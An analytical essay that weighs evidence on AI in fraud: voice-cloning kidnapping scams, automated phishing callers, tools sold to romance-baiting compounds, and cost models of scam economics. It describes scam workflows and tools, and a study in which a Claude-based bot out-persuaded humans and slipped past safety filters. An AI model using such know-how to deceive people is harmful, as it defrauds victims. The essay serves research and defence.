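The daughter did not make the call, so a person or a program imitated her. The evidence that it was a program is Brightwell's statement that nobody could have convinced her it was someone else. Her family believes the criminals copied the voice from videos on social media. But FOX 13's *Dover woman loses $15K after scammers used artificial intelligence to impersonate daughter* reports that detectives had not publicly confirmed the use of AI, and neither outlet mentions a recording of the call.

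Brightwell told WFLA she knew her daughter's cry. Yet sobbing probably hides much of what makes a voice recognisable, which would help a young woman acting the part as much as a clone. The two outlets also disagree about the telephone number. WFLA reports that it looked like the daughter's, while in FOX 13's version the confiscated phone explained why the caller was using a different one. If WFLA is right, Brightwell had a reason to believe the call before anyone spoke.

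Later records of the case vary in how much of this doubt they keep. The AI Incident Database's *Sharon Brightwell* page refers to a "purportedly" cloned voice. The OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Scam Defrauds Florida Woman of $15,000* (2025), an entry in an AI incident monitor, counts the case as harm directly caused by AI because a newspaper article explicitly states that the voice was cloned. An article can state this without anyone having tested the claim. Readers who find the case in several places may mistake repetition for confirmation, but the outlets that interviewed Brightwell had only her family's belief as evidence.

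In October 2026, Y102.5 Charleston's *AI Voice Scam Cons California Mom in Five-Hour Kidnapping Hoax* (2026) described a mother who lost $5,400 after hearing what was reportedly a clone of her daughter's voice. A marketing professor interviewed in *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) explains that a familiar voice lowers people's defences, an effect any good imitation would have.

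*Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone a Sheriff's Voice* (Cole, 2026) reports that police, rather than a frightened parent, concluded that criminals had copied a sheriff's voice. People who work with a sheriff can judge an imitation of him calmly, but their opinion is not a forensic test.

### A $21 million ring with human callers

The people who called Brightwell followed an established script. In March 2025 US prosecutors announced charges against 25 Canadians over a "grandparent scam" run from call centres in the Montreal area between the summer of 2021 and June 2024. According to their announcement, published by the IRS as *25 Canadian nationals charged in Vermont* (2025), callers posed as a grandchild who had been arrested after a car crash. Other members of the ring then posed as the grandchild's lawyer and often told the victim that a "gag order" prevented her from discussing the arrest.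 Someone posing as a bail bondsman collected the cash from the victim's home. The ring allegedly took more than $21 million from elderly people in over 40 states.

People did the talking on these calls. When Canadian police searched the call centres on 4 June 2024, they found many of the defendants calling elderly people in Virginia. The IRS's *Canadian man detained in connection with “grandparent scam” indictment* (2026) describes a script the callers had refined over time. One defendant, who allegedly played the lawyer and has pleaded not guilty, had lists on his desk with the names, addresses, telephone numbers, ages and annual incomes of elderly Americans.

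None of the prosecutors' announcements mentions AI, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 973* lists the ring as "allegedly" using cloned voices of the victims' grandchildren. Some of the callers may have tried it, since the announcements don't rule it out. But the lists, as prosecutors describe them, contained information about the people to be called and nothing about their grandchildren. To use a clone, the ring would have had to identify a grandchild for each name and find a recording of that grandchild speaking, which is a lot of work for a call centre that can dial the next number instead.

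Most of the charges are still allegations, but Valley News (2025) reported that courts had sentenced roughly half a dozen defendants by October 2025. Police have also arrested the ring's alleged leader, according to Global News. The IRS's *Seven additional Canadian nationals charged* (2026) puts the number of people charged in Vermont at 41.

The ring took an average of about $7 million a year. The FBI's 2025 figure for AI-related distress calls across the whole United States was just over $5 million. That figure misses victims who never suspected a clone, but it is not evidence that cloning has overtaken the older method. Cloning may matter more as criminals move away from targeting grandparents. SecureWorld reports, citing the FBI, that they now impersonate a wider range of relatives and friends, and a parent who recently spoke to her daughter is presumably harder to fool than a grandparent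 who hasn't heard from a grandson in months.

### Copying a voice and replacing the caller

Even if the criminals cloned the voice of Brightwell's daughter, the clone saved them little work. The "daughter" cried, told her story and handed over to the lawyer, who was a stranger to Brightwell and so could use any voice. He gave the instructions and dealt with Brightwell's reactions. A cloned voice makes a call more believable to only one family, so criminals need a new clone for each family they target.

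An automated caller saves labour instead. A person can talk to only one victim at a time, so a call centre that wants to hold 30 conversations at once has to recruit 30 people, pay them and trust them not to talk to the police. Software can hold all 30 without human callers, and it can pose as a bank or a charity without imitating anyone the victim knows. A criminal could combine the two methods by having software hold the conversation in the daughter's cloned voice, but the public accounts of the family cases don't establish that anyone has.

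Criminals could automate calls with recordings long before language models existed. ASU Now's *Study reveals how phone phishing catches its prey* (2019) reports on ten experiments from March 2017 in which researchers sent recorded messages to 3,000 people at work. The recordings asked for the last four digits of the recipient's Social Security number, and 3.7% of recipients may have entered them. The rate was highest, at 10.33%, for a message about an approaching payday that seemed to come from the employer's own telephone system. An automated caller that uses a language model can at least try to answer questions and calm someone who hesitates, which a recording can't do.

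### ViKing and the role-played employees

In *Sounds Vishy*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a caller could get people to give away information. They recruited 240 participants online and asked each to play an employee of an invented company with access to both sensitive and harmless information. They divided the participants into four groups and gave each group a more explicit warning about telephone fraud than the last. Their automated caller, ViKing, then phoned the participants and tried to obtain the sensitive information.

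ViKing got the information from 52% of participants overall, 77% of those who received no warning, and 33% of those who received the strongest warning. About 68% of participants found the conversation realistic. Running the system cost between $0.50 and $1.16 per success, depending on how wary the participants were.

The participants were giving away an invented company's secrets in a game, and they may have felt that being unhelpful to a caller meant playing badly. Figueiredo and colleagues accept that the rates do not apply directly to real calls. The strongest warnings cut disclosure from 77% to 33%, and that drop is more informative than either figure alone because all four groups were playing the same game.

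The experiment tested only an automated caller, with no human caller for comparison, so it can't show whether criminals would deceive more or fewer people by replacing their staff with software.

### The 2026 study of 4,100 adults

*Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison. The researchers were from Harvard and Meta, apart from one independent researcher, and some had also worked on the email experiment with the 54% click rate. They recruited 4,100 people, about 17 times as many as in the ViKing experiment, to represent American adults who use the internet. They also interviewed 12 people in depth, either from this sample or in addition to it.

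 Each participant heard one recording, or read one transcript, of a scam call and rated it on five-point scales.

The calls followed five scenarios. In three, an unknown caller claimed to represent MasterCard or Gmail or asked for a donation. The other two were emergencies, labelled "Police-Grandma" and "Sister-in-distress". The voices came from six AI systems (Llama Full Duplex, Sesame, Gemini, OpenAI's Advanced Voice Mode, Play.AI and ElevenLabs) and from human speakers. The team randomly assigned participants to 37 combinations of scenario and voice or text, with about 110 people in each.

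Overall, 16.5% of participants complied, counting both those who answered "yes" and those who answered "unsure". The sister in distress, whose voice was an ElevenLabs clone, had the highest rate at 36.1%. The next highest were a human asking for a donation, at 32.6%, and the human-voiced grandmother scenario, at 24.1%. With about 110 people in a group, each rate has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the gap between the cloned sister and the human fundraiser could easily be due to chance.

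The "sister" that group heard was also a stranger in a prepared recording, not a copy of each participant's own sister, so the result reflects the appeal of a family emergency more than the effect of a familiar voice. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether a cloned voice would have made the difference with Brightwell.

Heiding and colleagues conclude that Sesame and ElevenLabs performed as well as human callers in many of the tests and sometimes better. The donation scenario may be an exception. The odds of complying with it were about three times the odds for the MasterCard call, which had a compliance rate of roughly 10% according to the other published figures. That implies a rate of about 24% for the donation request across voices, below the 32.6% for the human speaker. This estimate is rough, but it is a reason not to assume that the best AI voices match a person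 in every kind of call.

Participants' ratings of how persuasive the caller was predicted compliance better than their ratings of how human it sounded. This held whether they thought the caller was a person or a machine. Many probably had trouble telling which it was, since they also took most of the human speakers for AI. If the finding holds for real calls, a criminal gains more from a better story than from a more natural voice, and a victim who realises she is talking to software may still be deceived, since many real companies also use automated callers.

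But the finding is only a correlation. The same people rated the caller's persuasiveness and said whether they would comply, and someone inclined to comply will naturally call the caller persuasive. The interviews suggest the voice still matters. Several interviewees said something in the sound of the AI calls had made them suspicious, while the same words on paper seemed less artificial.

The study is less like a real fraud than ViKing was in one respect, because its participants judged a finished recording or transcript. They could not question the caller or hear a reply to their doubts, and none of them lost any money.

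| Study | What people received | Setting | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded calls, 2017 | A recorded message | Real telephones at work | Possibly entering four digits | 3.7% |
| ViKing, 2025 | A live automated call | Role-play | Disclosing invented sensitive information | 52% |
| Heiding and colleagues, 2026 | A recording or transcript | Survey | Answering "yes" or "unsure" | 16.5% |

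The three rates measure different things, so they don't show whether automated callers have become more or less effective. The lowest comes from the only study in which people answered their own phones and had something to lose.

### Whether automated calls would pay

Heiding and colleagues also estimate what an hour of calling would earn. Paying a human caller American wages would lose the scammer $27. The systems from Llama, OpenAI and Play.AI would also lose money, while Gemini, Sesame and ElevenLabs would make between $1 and $3. The researchers add a development cost of $16,120 for 260 hours of programming, the same as in the email study. To recover it, a scammer would have to call around the clock for 226 days with ElevenLabs, 282 with Gemini or 655 with Sesame.

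The loss for human callers is hard to reconcile with the Montreal ring's earnings. If all 41 people charged had shared the $21 million equally, each would have received about $170,000 a year before expenses. The ring called elderly people whose incomes it knew and asked them for thousands or tens of thousands of dollars, so an average across a general population and several milder scams may not apply to it. Its members may also have worked for a share of the proceeds instead of an hourly wage.

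The comparison depends heavily on wages. If the voice study used the email study's American wage of $34.55 an hour, its human caller would bring in about $7.50 an hour before wages. A caller paid the global average of $2.25 would then make a profit of about $5 an hour, more than any of the AI systems. In an online comment, Heiding cites the email study's finding that AI is more cost-efficient than even scammers in lower-income countries. But that study assumed that automation saves nearly all the time spent on an email, whereas an automated call lasts about as long as a human one. Automated callers have to make up the difference with a low cost per minute and many simultaneous calls.

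### Balonx and its automated bank employee

In August 2026 the security company Group-IB described Balonx Sistema, a Mexican service that rents fraud tools to other criminals by the week and targets customers of more than 20 financial institutions. Its main product imitates banks' websites. Another, CallFlow, uses commercial AI services to phone people and talk to them as "Carolina", an invented bank employee.

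Group-IB found CallFlow's control panel, with campaigns aimed at several banks and a list of telephone numbers linked to one of them. This is stronger evidence of criminal use than a laboratory test, but it doesn't identify anyone who lost money after talking to Carolina. The service as a whole had collected the login or financial details of more than 1,100 people since at least October 2025, but Group-IB does not say how many of them, if any, CallFlow had reached, and it did not publish the success rate displayed on the control panel.

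Group-IB estimates earnings of 1,728,000 pesos, or about $99,000, from 12 regular users. This equals what 12 customers would pay over 48 weeks at the cheaper subscription price of 3,000 pesos a week, so the figure probably represents the operator's fees and not money stolen from bank customers.

Group-IB also claims that most victims could not tell Carolina from a human employee, but it reports no test of this. It says one criminal could run hundreds of calls at once, though CallFlow's default limit is 30.

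Thirty lines in constant use would still recover the $16,120 in about eight days, instead of the 226 days needed with one line, if each earned the roughly $3 an hour that Heiding and colleagues estimate for ElevenLabs. Real lines would not stay that busy, because few people answer a call from their bank at night and a list of good numbers eventually runs out. A criminal who reached more victims would also need more accounts to receive their money or, in a family-emergency scam, more drivers to collect the cash.

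## Language models and face swapping in romance-baiting compounds

Romance-baiting is fraud in which a scammer builds a friendship or romance over weeks and then steers the victim into a fake investment. It is widely known as pig butchering, but many researchers avoid that name because it dehumanises the victims. Gangs already run thousands of these conversations at once, with people typing most of the messages. Many of these workers are in guarded compounds in Cambodia, Myanmar and Laos, where the gangs force them to write to strangers. The UN human rights office estimates that 300,000 or more people, from 66 countries, have been forced into this work, according to JURIST's *UN calls human trafficking for cyber-scam operations a ‘wicked problem’*.

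ABC News' *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026), an Associated Press investigation, describes the work of Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man whom traffickers took to a compound in Myanmar. He posed as Ella, a 28-year-old from Singapore, and had four days to make each victim fall in love. On a typical shift he chatted with more than 100 people while supervisors walked between the desks with electric batons. Records he smuggled out show some 50,000 targets in one month, or about 1,700 a day, so most can't have received much more than an opening message.

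So far, the evidence shows language models helping workers in these compounds far more than replacing them, although scripted, written work looks easy to automate.

### How a compound divides the work

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) maps a division of about 300 people in Myanmar, using floor plans that trafficking victims sketched and staffing figures that its personnel office confirmed.

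Low-level workers make the first contact, often by pretending to have texted a wrong number. In the first few conversations, they have to find out the target's age, job, family background and investment experience. The team then drops people who have little money, seldom reply or keep raising doubts.

The same kind of worker then builds trust through daily messages, using a script and a persona. One survivor posed as a successful woman in the beauty industry, which most men ask few questions about.

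Once the victim trusts the persona, a senior specialist takes over. The specialist gets the victim to deposit money on a fake trading site, shows false profits and often allows a small withdrawal to show that the site pays. When the victim has deposited much more and asks for it back, the specialist invents fees or technical faults. The site is a minor expense, and one trafficked worker had heard that a copy costs little more than $200.

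In the mapped division, 87% of the staff, about 260 people, worked on first contact and trust-building. The other 13% extracted the money, laundered it, ran the technology and managed everyone else. Gressel and colleagues infer that 87% of the labour in these scams is ready for automation, but the figure is a share of staff in one division. It doesn't measure how much of the income depends on the few specialists, whom a gang would still need after replacing everybody else.

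The evidence for the handover to senior staff is stronger. According to the paper's appendix, 127 of 145 insiders described systematic handovers, though according to its main text all 145 did. Insiders explained that the last stage is short and requires improvisation, and that a mistake there can waste weeks of work. The gang accused of stealing $129 million by imitating executives seems to have reasoned similarly, since one of its members allegedly played the lawyer himself.

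### Who the insiders were

The researchers interviewed these 145 people between 2022 and 2025. Low-level workers, mostly trafficking survivors, made up 115 of them. The other 30 held higher positions or provided services, and included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The team found them through charities, survivor networks and its own contacts. For safety, it took notes instead of recording the interviews.

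This was probably the only practical way to reach such people, but it limited the sample to those who were safe, stable and willing to talk. The sample likely underrepresents workers who are still inside, or who took the job voluntarily and have no reason to contact a charity.

Only 34 of the interviews, all from late 2024 onwards, covered AI in any depth. All 34 people mentioned using it every day. They were not a random sample, and several may have come from the same compound, so their answers are weaker evidence than the same answers from a random sample, which would suggest that at least nine in ten workers used AI.

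### What the workers use AI for

The interviewees all named ChatGPT as a tool they used. Managers had told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of surveillance by the Chinese government. In the table, "routine" means that at least 75% of the interviewees reported that group of uses, and "emerging" means that fewer than 35% did.

| Use | Prevalence | What the worker still does |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting a draft in a chosen tone | Routine | Writes the draft and sends the result |
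| Translating messages | Routine | Copies the text in and out |
| Drafting a reply from the chat so far | Routine | Supplies the chat and sends the reply |
| Swapping faces in short video calls | Routine | Appears on camera and talks |
| Varying the wording of opening messages | Emerging | Deals with the people who answer |
| Answering several victims at once | Emerging | Supervises the conversations |

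Workers use face swapping because their faces don't match the persona's photographs and a victim may eventually ask for a video call. The researchers describe these calls as rare but face swapping as routine. Both can be true if most workers knew of the practice and each victim saw it only once or twice. A brief call leaves less time for visible mistakes and awkward questions. Face swapping isn't essential, since some compounds instead put a real person who resembles the persona on camera.

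Other evidence supports what the interviews reported about chatbots. In Insurance Journal's *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025), Duncan Okindo, a Kenyan who spent four months in the KK Park compound on the Myanmar-Thailand border, speaks under his own name about how the compound used AI. OpenAI found a romance-baiting group using its model to write short comments on targets' social media posts, mostly about golf, and then what looked like private messages.

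Translation probably changes the work most. Koorimannil, whose native language is Malayalam, wrote to a pastry chef in Turkey, a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan and a port officer in Argentina, which he could hardly have done without some kind of translation. But Google Translate existed long before ChatGPT, so a language model adds only a more natural tone and replies that fit the conversation to what ordinary machine translation already offered. Nobody has measured how many more victims pay because of that.

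### Software sold to the compounds

Copying text in and out of ChatGPT is slow, so software companies have built products that spare workers this step. In *Deceptive by Design*, Di Girolamo (2026) examined two sets of tools that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines had described in interviews. He works for C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates international crime and conflict, and collaborated with the Associated Press.

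KT Smart Translation connects to 14 social media and messaging platforms and translates more than 100 languages. It also translates the chat logs into Chinese so supervisors can read what their workers write. A built-in chatbot stores facts about a profession and suggests answers that someone in that profession would give. A worker using it could claim to be an engineer, while the survivor who posed as a beauty entrepreneur needed a job that people would ask few questions about.

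The other set came from a supplier called 007TG. One of its programs, SCRM Champion, suggested or automated replies on 15 platforms and kept sales-style records on each target so that one worker could pass a victim on to another. A second, CloudSeven, took random screenshots of employees' desktops and produced AI-written reports on their behaviour. Such tools make a captive workforce cheaper to supervise. This may delay automation, because replacing workers would then save less on supervision.

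Di Girolamo worked from program code, archived websites and advertisements, so he can show which functions the suppliers offered but not how often workers used them. 007TG closed in December 2025 and blamed hackers. According to ABC News, analysts traced tens of millions of dollars to scammers who had bought these tools, but that sum includes all the money traced to them, whether or not AI helped them take it.

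Eric Huber, who works on disrupting criminals at TD Bank, demonstrated similar products at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. *Research reveals how criminal gangs are using AI to improve financial scams* (Witts, 2026) describes one called Editone. A worker loads the victim's profile and an invented persona into it to get more convincing replies, and it also includes voice cloning. Another program tracks each victim's progress through the fraud and sets daily contact targets, and supervisors punish workers who miss them. Huber stressed that such tools "help some poor person do the scamming" rather than automate it. The other main account of his talk, *AI Sends Global Crime Syndicates into Fraud Nirvana* (Seals, 2026), deals mostly with forged identity images that criminals use against banks.

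Police and UN statements agree with this picture but give less detail. UN News (2026) lists deepfakes and voice cloning among the activities of the networks that run the compounds, and The Next Web's *Interpol reports a sharp rise in cybercrime and scams across Asia* reports that Interpol describes AI use on an industrial scale. Interpol has calculated that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times as profitable as traditional methods, according to Seals. This figure isn't specific to compounds, and gangs that buy AI tools may already have been more profitable.

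### A week of messages from a person and a model

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether software could build trust on its own. In early 2025 they enrolled 32 people from a university community and related networks; 10 withdrew, leaving 22 for the analysis. They told participants the study was about how people form relationships online. For seven days, each participant spent at least 15 minutes a day messaging each of two partners on WhatsApp.

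One partner was a person, and the other was a program built mainly on the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The program delayed its replies, kept summaries of earlier days and restarted conversations that had gone quiet. Both partners followed a daily plan adapted from scammers' playbooks but kept the conversation platonic. On the last day, each asked the participant to install a harmless app.

The model persuaded 46% of participants to do so, while the human partners persuaded 18%. Participants also trusted the model more, rating it 3.78 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.31 for the human partners. They sent the model 70% to 80% of their messages.

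The difference in compliance is less certain than it looks because the percentages correspond to only about 10 people who obeyed the model and 4 who obeyed the person. Everyone received both requests, so the evidence for a difference comes from those who agreed to only one. If all four who obeyed the person also obeyed the model, then six obeyed only the model and nobody obeyed only the person. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 3% of the time. If even one participant obeyed only the person, that figure rises to 7%, above the usual 5% threshold. The evidence for a difference in trust is stronger, with a corresponding probability of 0.7%.

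The requests also differed. The human partners recommended a puzzle app, while the model asked people to try and review a productivity app that its persona had supposedly helped to improve, work it had mentioned two days earlier. Many people would do that favour for a friend but ignore a tip about a game. *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (Greenberg, 2026) reports that the researchers used different requests because two identical ones would have made participants suspicious. They could have avoided suspicion and still made a fair comparison by having the person ask for the favour in half the cases and the model in the other half.

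The human partners came from the same university and had six hours of training, although Greenberg calls the human side an expert in romance scams. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers have months of practice and the desperate motivation of forced labour. Unlike Koorimannil, though, the human partners didn't have 100 other people to answer. A model can give every victim the same attention, and participants praised it as a good listener, so its advantage may be larger in a compound than in the experiment.

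The experiment also didn't test a worker using a chatbot, which is the arrangement compounds use. It compared the model with unaided people, so it doesn't show how much better a model does alone than a worker who already uses one to draft replies. A gang would need to know that to decide whether to dismiss its workers.

The rates are weak evidence of how many victims would hand over money. Both partners had introduced themselves as part of the study team, so participants had some reason to think that an app they recommended was safe, and installing it was free. The study's length is less of a problem than it seems, because the low-level worker only has to gain enough trust to pass the victim on, and Koorimannil had four days for that.

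Greenberg reports that only one participant concluded unprompted that a partner was a machine. When the researchers revealed that one of the two partners was a machine, 20 of the 22 participants identified it correctly. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more obvious than they were. That bias could explain why people felt sure afterwards, but not why they were right so often, since guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers. People evidently had clues but overlooked them because they had no reason to look. Even so, a test that exposes machines would offer little protection at present, because whoever is sending the messages is usually human.

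Gressel and colleagues also found that the safety filters they tested did not reliably recognise romance-baiting, because most of the conversation is friendly and harmless in itself. Anthropic, which makes Claude, told Greenberg that the experiment used a model it no longer offers, and that Claude Opus 5 responded appropriately in 97% of simulated romance scams. The researchers replied that this rate probably applies to conversations that include a request for money, which they expect gangs to have people make.

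### Whether the compounds still rely on people in late 2026

In their interviews, Gressel and colleagues heard of no compound that had automated the whole fraud, or all of the trust-building, but they did receive reports of automated first contact. Ling Li, a member of the team, told Fortune (2025) that AI already writes and sends the opening messages in some centres.

Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than access to a language model. Workers at keyboards would probably not know what their managers pay for software, so the claim's reliability depends on the managers and technical staff among the 34. In July 2026 the researchers still thought the claim might be true. They told Greenberg that compounds pay their captives little or nothing and sometimes collect a ransom for releasing them. But they have not published a comparison of the two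 costs, and the price of using a model has been falling.

NDTV's *Cybercrime Gangs Extorted Over $88 Billion In Scams From Asia-Pacific* covers a July 2026 assessment by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, which forecasts that criminal groups will adopt AI systems that find and deceive victims more autonomously. The office also found recruitment advertisements for people who speak German, Polish, Dutch, Swedish and other European languages. Di Girolamo argues that translation software lets gangs recruit workers whatever languages they speak, but gangs would have little reason to advertise for Swedish speakers if the software were good enough for every part of the job. They may need these speakers for telephone and video calls, or for the final stage.

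Gressel and colleagues predicted that police raids would push gangs towards automation, since software doesn't require housing for workers. Police have carried out many raids since. Cambodia's crackdown left thousands of freed workers stranded in Phnom Penh, according to NPR's *Freed from Cambodia's scam compounds, trafficking victims face a new crisis* (2026). Yet satellite images show at least 25 new compounds in Myanmar since a crackdown there in autumn 2025, ABC News reports. The UN office found gangs moving to East Timor, Pacific island states and parts of Africa. Marketplace's *Behind the scenes of an abandoned cyber-scam compound* (2026) reported in the autumn that fraud operations were still active in Cambodia too. So far, the gangs' visible response to raids has been to move their workers or find new ones.

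An automated operation would be much harder to detect, because it would leave no survivors to interview and no dormitories to photograph by satellite. Erin West, a former prosecutor who now runs an anti-scam organisation, told Greenberg that such a business could fit into a two-bedroom apartment. There are signs of a market for one. In *How AI-accelerated scam infrastructure is commoditizing fraud in the agentic era*, Elizen, Santos and Sell describe phone farms, which are banks of phones operated by software and sold as kits for romance scams and other frauds. They estimate that a farm costs $2,790 a month to run. Their employer sells fraud protection, and a price is not evidence that anyone has lost money to such a farm. But a gang that used one would need far fewer people than the division in Myanmar.

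## Which capability lowers the cost of deception most

Replacing workers with software saves on conversations, but a fraud has other costs too, and even a large saving at one step may barely affect the total. A simple model combines them:

profit per person contacted = r(s × g − h) − c

Here c is the cost of contacting one person, and r is the chance of a reply, such as a click or a telephone number left on a form. The cost of handling a reply is h, the chance that a reply ends in payment is s, and g is what the criminal keeps from each payment. Heiding and colleagues used a similar formula for phishing emails but left out h.

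Suppose a message costs 1 cent to send, 1% of recipients reply and 5% of those pay. The criminal keeps $2,000 from each payment and spends $40 of labour on each reply, so the profit is 59 cents per person contacted. Making messages free would raise this to only 60 cents, whereas cutting the cost of handling replies by 90% would raise it to 95 cents.

| Capability | Term it mainly changes | How |
|---|---|---|
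| Fluent writing and translation | r and h | Reaches people whose language the criminal doesn't know, and speeds up replies |
| Automatic personalisation | c and r | Does the research on each person and makes the message more relevant |
| Voice cloning | s | Makes a request or a confirmation more believable |
| Synthetic video | s in a private meeting, r in an advertisement | Removes doubts, or attracts more responses |
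| Automated conversation | h | Replaces hours of typing or talking |

Personalisation lowers c only for a criminal who would otherwise research each person by hand. A criminal who would otherwise send everybody the same email pays slightly more per message but gets more replies. Voice cloning and synthetic video can also raise g, because a criminal posing as a familiar executive can plausibly ask for a larger sum.

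### Why an implausible story can pay

The formula helps explain why many scam emails mentioned Nigeria even though the country was already notorious for them. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, looked at emails offering a share of a hidden fortune. In one online collection, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money, and another 34% named some other West African country.

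Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued that the implausibility helps the scammer. Sending the email takes almost no effort, but every reply starts a long correspondence, which is wasted on people who believe the story for a while and then back out. An absurd story stops most of them from replying, so the reply rate r falls but the share of repliers who are successfully defrauded, s, rises.

In this invented example, a scammer sends one of two emails to 100,000 people at no cost and keeps $2,000 from each payment.

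| | Absurd story | Plausible story |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 20 | 1,000 |
| Payments | 4 | 10 |
| Result if each reply costs $50 to handle | $7,000 profit | $30,000 loss |
| Result if each reply costs $1 to handle | $7,980 profit | $19,000 profit |

The plausible story becomes the better choice once handling a reply costs less than about $12. It also produces more than twice as many victims.

The flyingpenguin blog post *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* objects that the argument is close to a tautology, and that victims fall for a scam because of particular biases, which can make them ignore warnings from friends and banks. Those biases matter for protecting people, but the arithmetic works whatever makes someone likely to pay. A better objection is that a collection of emails can't reveal why scammers chose their wording, since they may have copied letters that had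 worked before.

### When replies become cheap to handle

Answering replies is profitable if the share of repliers who pay is greater than the cost of handling a reply divided by the amount a payment brings in. If a payment brings in $2,000 and a reply costs $50 to handle, more than 2.5% of repliers have to pay. If handling costs $5, the share only has to exceed 0.25%. The scammer then has less reason to put off people who will probably never pay, and can afford to approach many of them.

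We can estimate the size of this effect from a numerical example Herley gives. In it, one person in 100 would pay, and a success earns nine times what a failed attempt costs. The scammer ranks people by how likely they are to pay, and given one person who would pay and one who wouldn't, he ranks them correctly 90% of the time. He profits most by approaching about 1.6% of the population, which reaches 34% of those who would pay.

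Suppose that software cuts the cost of an attempt to a tenth and victims pay as much as before. On the same curve, the best strategy is to approach about 19% of the population, which reaches 82% of those who would pay. The number of victims rises 2.4-fold and the number of people approached more than elevenfold, so most of the additional people approached lose only time.

Cheaper attempts also let poorer criminals take part. In another of Herley's examples, each attempt costs $20 and one in 1,000 succeeds. A criminal who starts with $10,000 has a 60% chance of running out of money before finding a victim. At $2 an attempt, that chance falls below 1%.

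Romance-baiting compounds fit this pattern because they open with a wrong-number text, which puts off few people, and filter their targets later. Captive labour had made these conversations cheap before language models became common, so AI extends an existing change.

Some volunteers keep scammers talking to waste their time, and Herley suggested that plausible targets who never pay could make a fraud unprofitable. This defence works much less well when a program talks for the scammer, because each conversation then costs little.

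### What a click costs

The field experiment by Czybik and colleagues provides the best data for comparing software with a person at the contact stage. At $0.03 for each automatically personalised email and a click rate of 10.0%, a click costs $0.30, or $0.45 at the higher figure of $0.045 an email. The click rate is a share of emails sent, which is the right basis because a criminal also pays for emails that never arrive.

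The emails the researcher wrote by hand had a click rate of 24.2%. Assuming each email took $5 of labour, a click cost about $20.70, but this result depends heavily on the $5 assumption. In the table, the two wages come from Heiding and colleagues' email study, and the time is the seven minutes the researcher spent on each email.

| Labour per human-written email | Basis | Cost per click | Multiple of $0.30 | Multiple of $0.45 |
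|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.26 | Seven minutes at the global average wage | $1.08 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| $1 | Assumption | $4.10 | 14 | 9 |
| $4.03 | Seven minutes at the US average wage | $16.70 | 56 | 37 |
| $5 | Assumption | $20.70 | 69 | 46 |
| $10 | Assumption | $41.30 | 138 | 92 |

Software is cheaper than the human in every row, by a factor ranging from about two to more than a hundred. The first row probably understates software's advantage, since someone on the global average wage is unlikely to match a senior phishing researcher writing in the recipients' language.

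Most criminals never wrote personal emails by hand, so their alternative to a personalised email is a generic one. Among people about whom public information was available, personalisation raised the click rate from 5.9% to 10.4%. If generic emails cost nothing, personalisation costs an extra $0.03 per recipient, or about $0.67 for each additional click. At $0.045 per email, each additional click costs $1.00.

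Under Heiding and colleagues' assumptions, a click is worth between $0.82 and $10.74, before any cost of handling it. Personalisation is therefore profitable under most of these assumptions, but could lose money at the bottom of the range. A generic email is still the cheapest way to get a click, but personalisation gets more clicks from a limited list of people.

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* adds weaker evidence that such emails are convincing. Its 70 survey participants found AI-written spear-phishing emails less suspicious than real ones collected by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. But emails probably reach that collection because somebody recognised them as phishing, so the comparison may favour the AI-written ones.

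A small gain in quality may not be worth much human time. In the email study, having a person check the automated emails raised the click rate by two percentage points but cut the estimated profit from $342 to $141 an hour, under the assumptions most favourable to the criminal. A criminal with unlimited addresses would skip the check, but it might be worth keeping if the list were short.

### From a click to a payment

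The cost of each successful deception follows from the same model:

cost per payment = (c ÷ r + h) ÷ s

The first term in the brackets is the cost of getting a reply, such as the $0.30 or $20.70 for a click. The next table assumes that 5% of people who click eventually pay, whoever wrote the email.

| Cost of handling one reply | Cost per payment, human-written email | Cost per payment, software-written email | Saving |
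|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $413 | $6 | 99% |
| $5 | $513 | $106 | 79% |
| $50 | $1,413 | $1,006 | 29% |
| $500 | $10,413 | $10,006 | 4% |

Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath (2024), in *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams*, claimed that automation cuts the cost of phishing attacks by more than 95%. The table shows that this could be true of a whole fraud only if the steps after the click cost almost nothing, as they might when a victim types a card number into a fake website. If a person has to talk to everyone who clicks, most of the cost remains.

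In this example, once a reply costs more than about $20 to handle, automating the conversation can save more than automating the research and writing of the email. With software-written emails, cutting the handling cost per reply, h, from $50 to $5 reduces the cost per payment from $1,006 to $106.

Replacing a human with cheaper software is worthwhile only if the software is nearly as persuasive. Suppose the average payment is $8,600, as it was at the call centres in *Scam Empire*, and the criminals keep all of it. A human who costs $50 per reply and persuades 5% of people earns them $380 per reply. Software that costs $5 per reply has to persuade almost 4.5% to earn as much. If it persuades only 4%, they earn $339 per reply, which is less than with the human despite a 90% cut in labour cost.

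The same arithmetic supports the compounds' practice of leaving the final stage to specialists.

### Costs that AI barely touches

The criminal doesn't keep everything the victim sends. Fideuram recovered more than half of its money, so g was at most about 44% of the sum stolen, before the launderers took their share. In the Singapore case of March 2025, the police recovered the whole payment, so g was zero no matter how convincing the imitation was.

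Similarly, Herley argued that criminals can collect millions of stolen passwords but need to recruit and manage money mules to empty the accounts. AI-generated identity documents may help criminals open accounts to receive the money, but someone still has to control those accounts and move the money on before a bank freezes it.

Laundering can therefore limit how much a gang gains from better deception. If its mules can move only $100,000 a week, twice as many victims willing to pay won't double its income. To launder more, the gang has to find more accounts or pay launderers more, and either reduces g.

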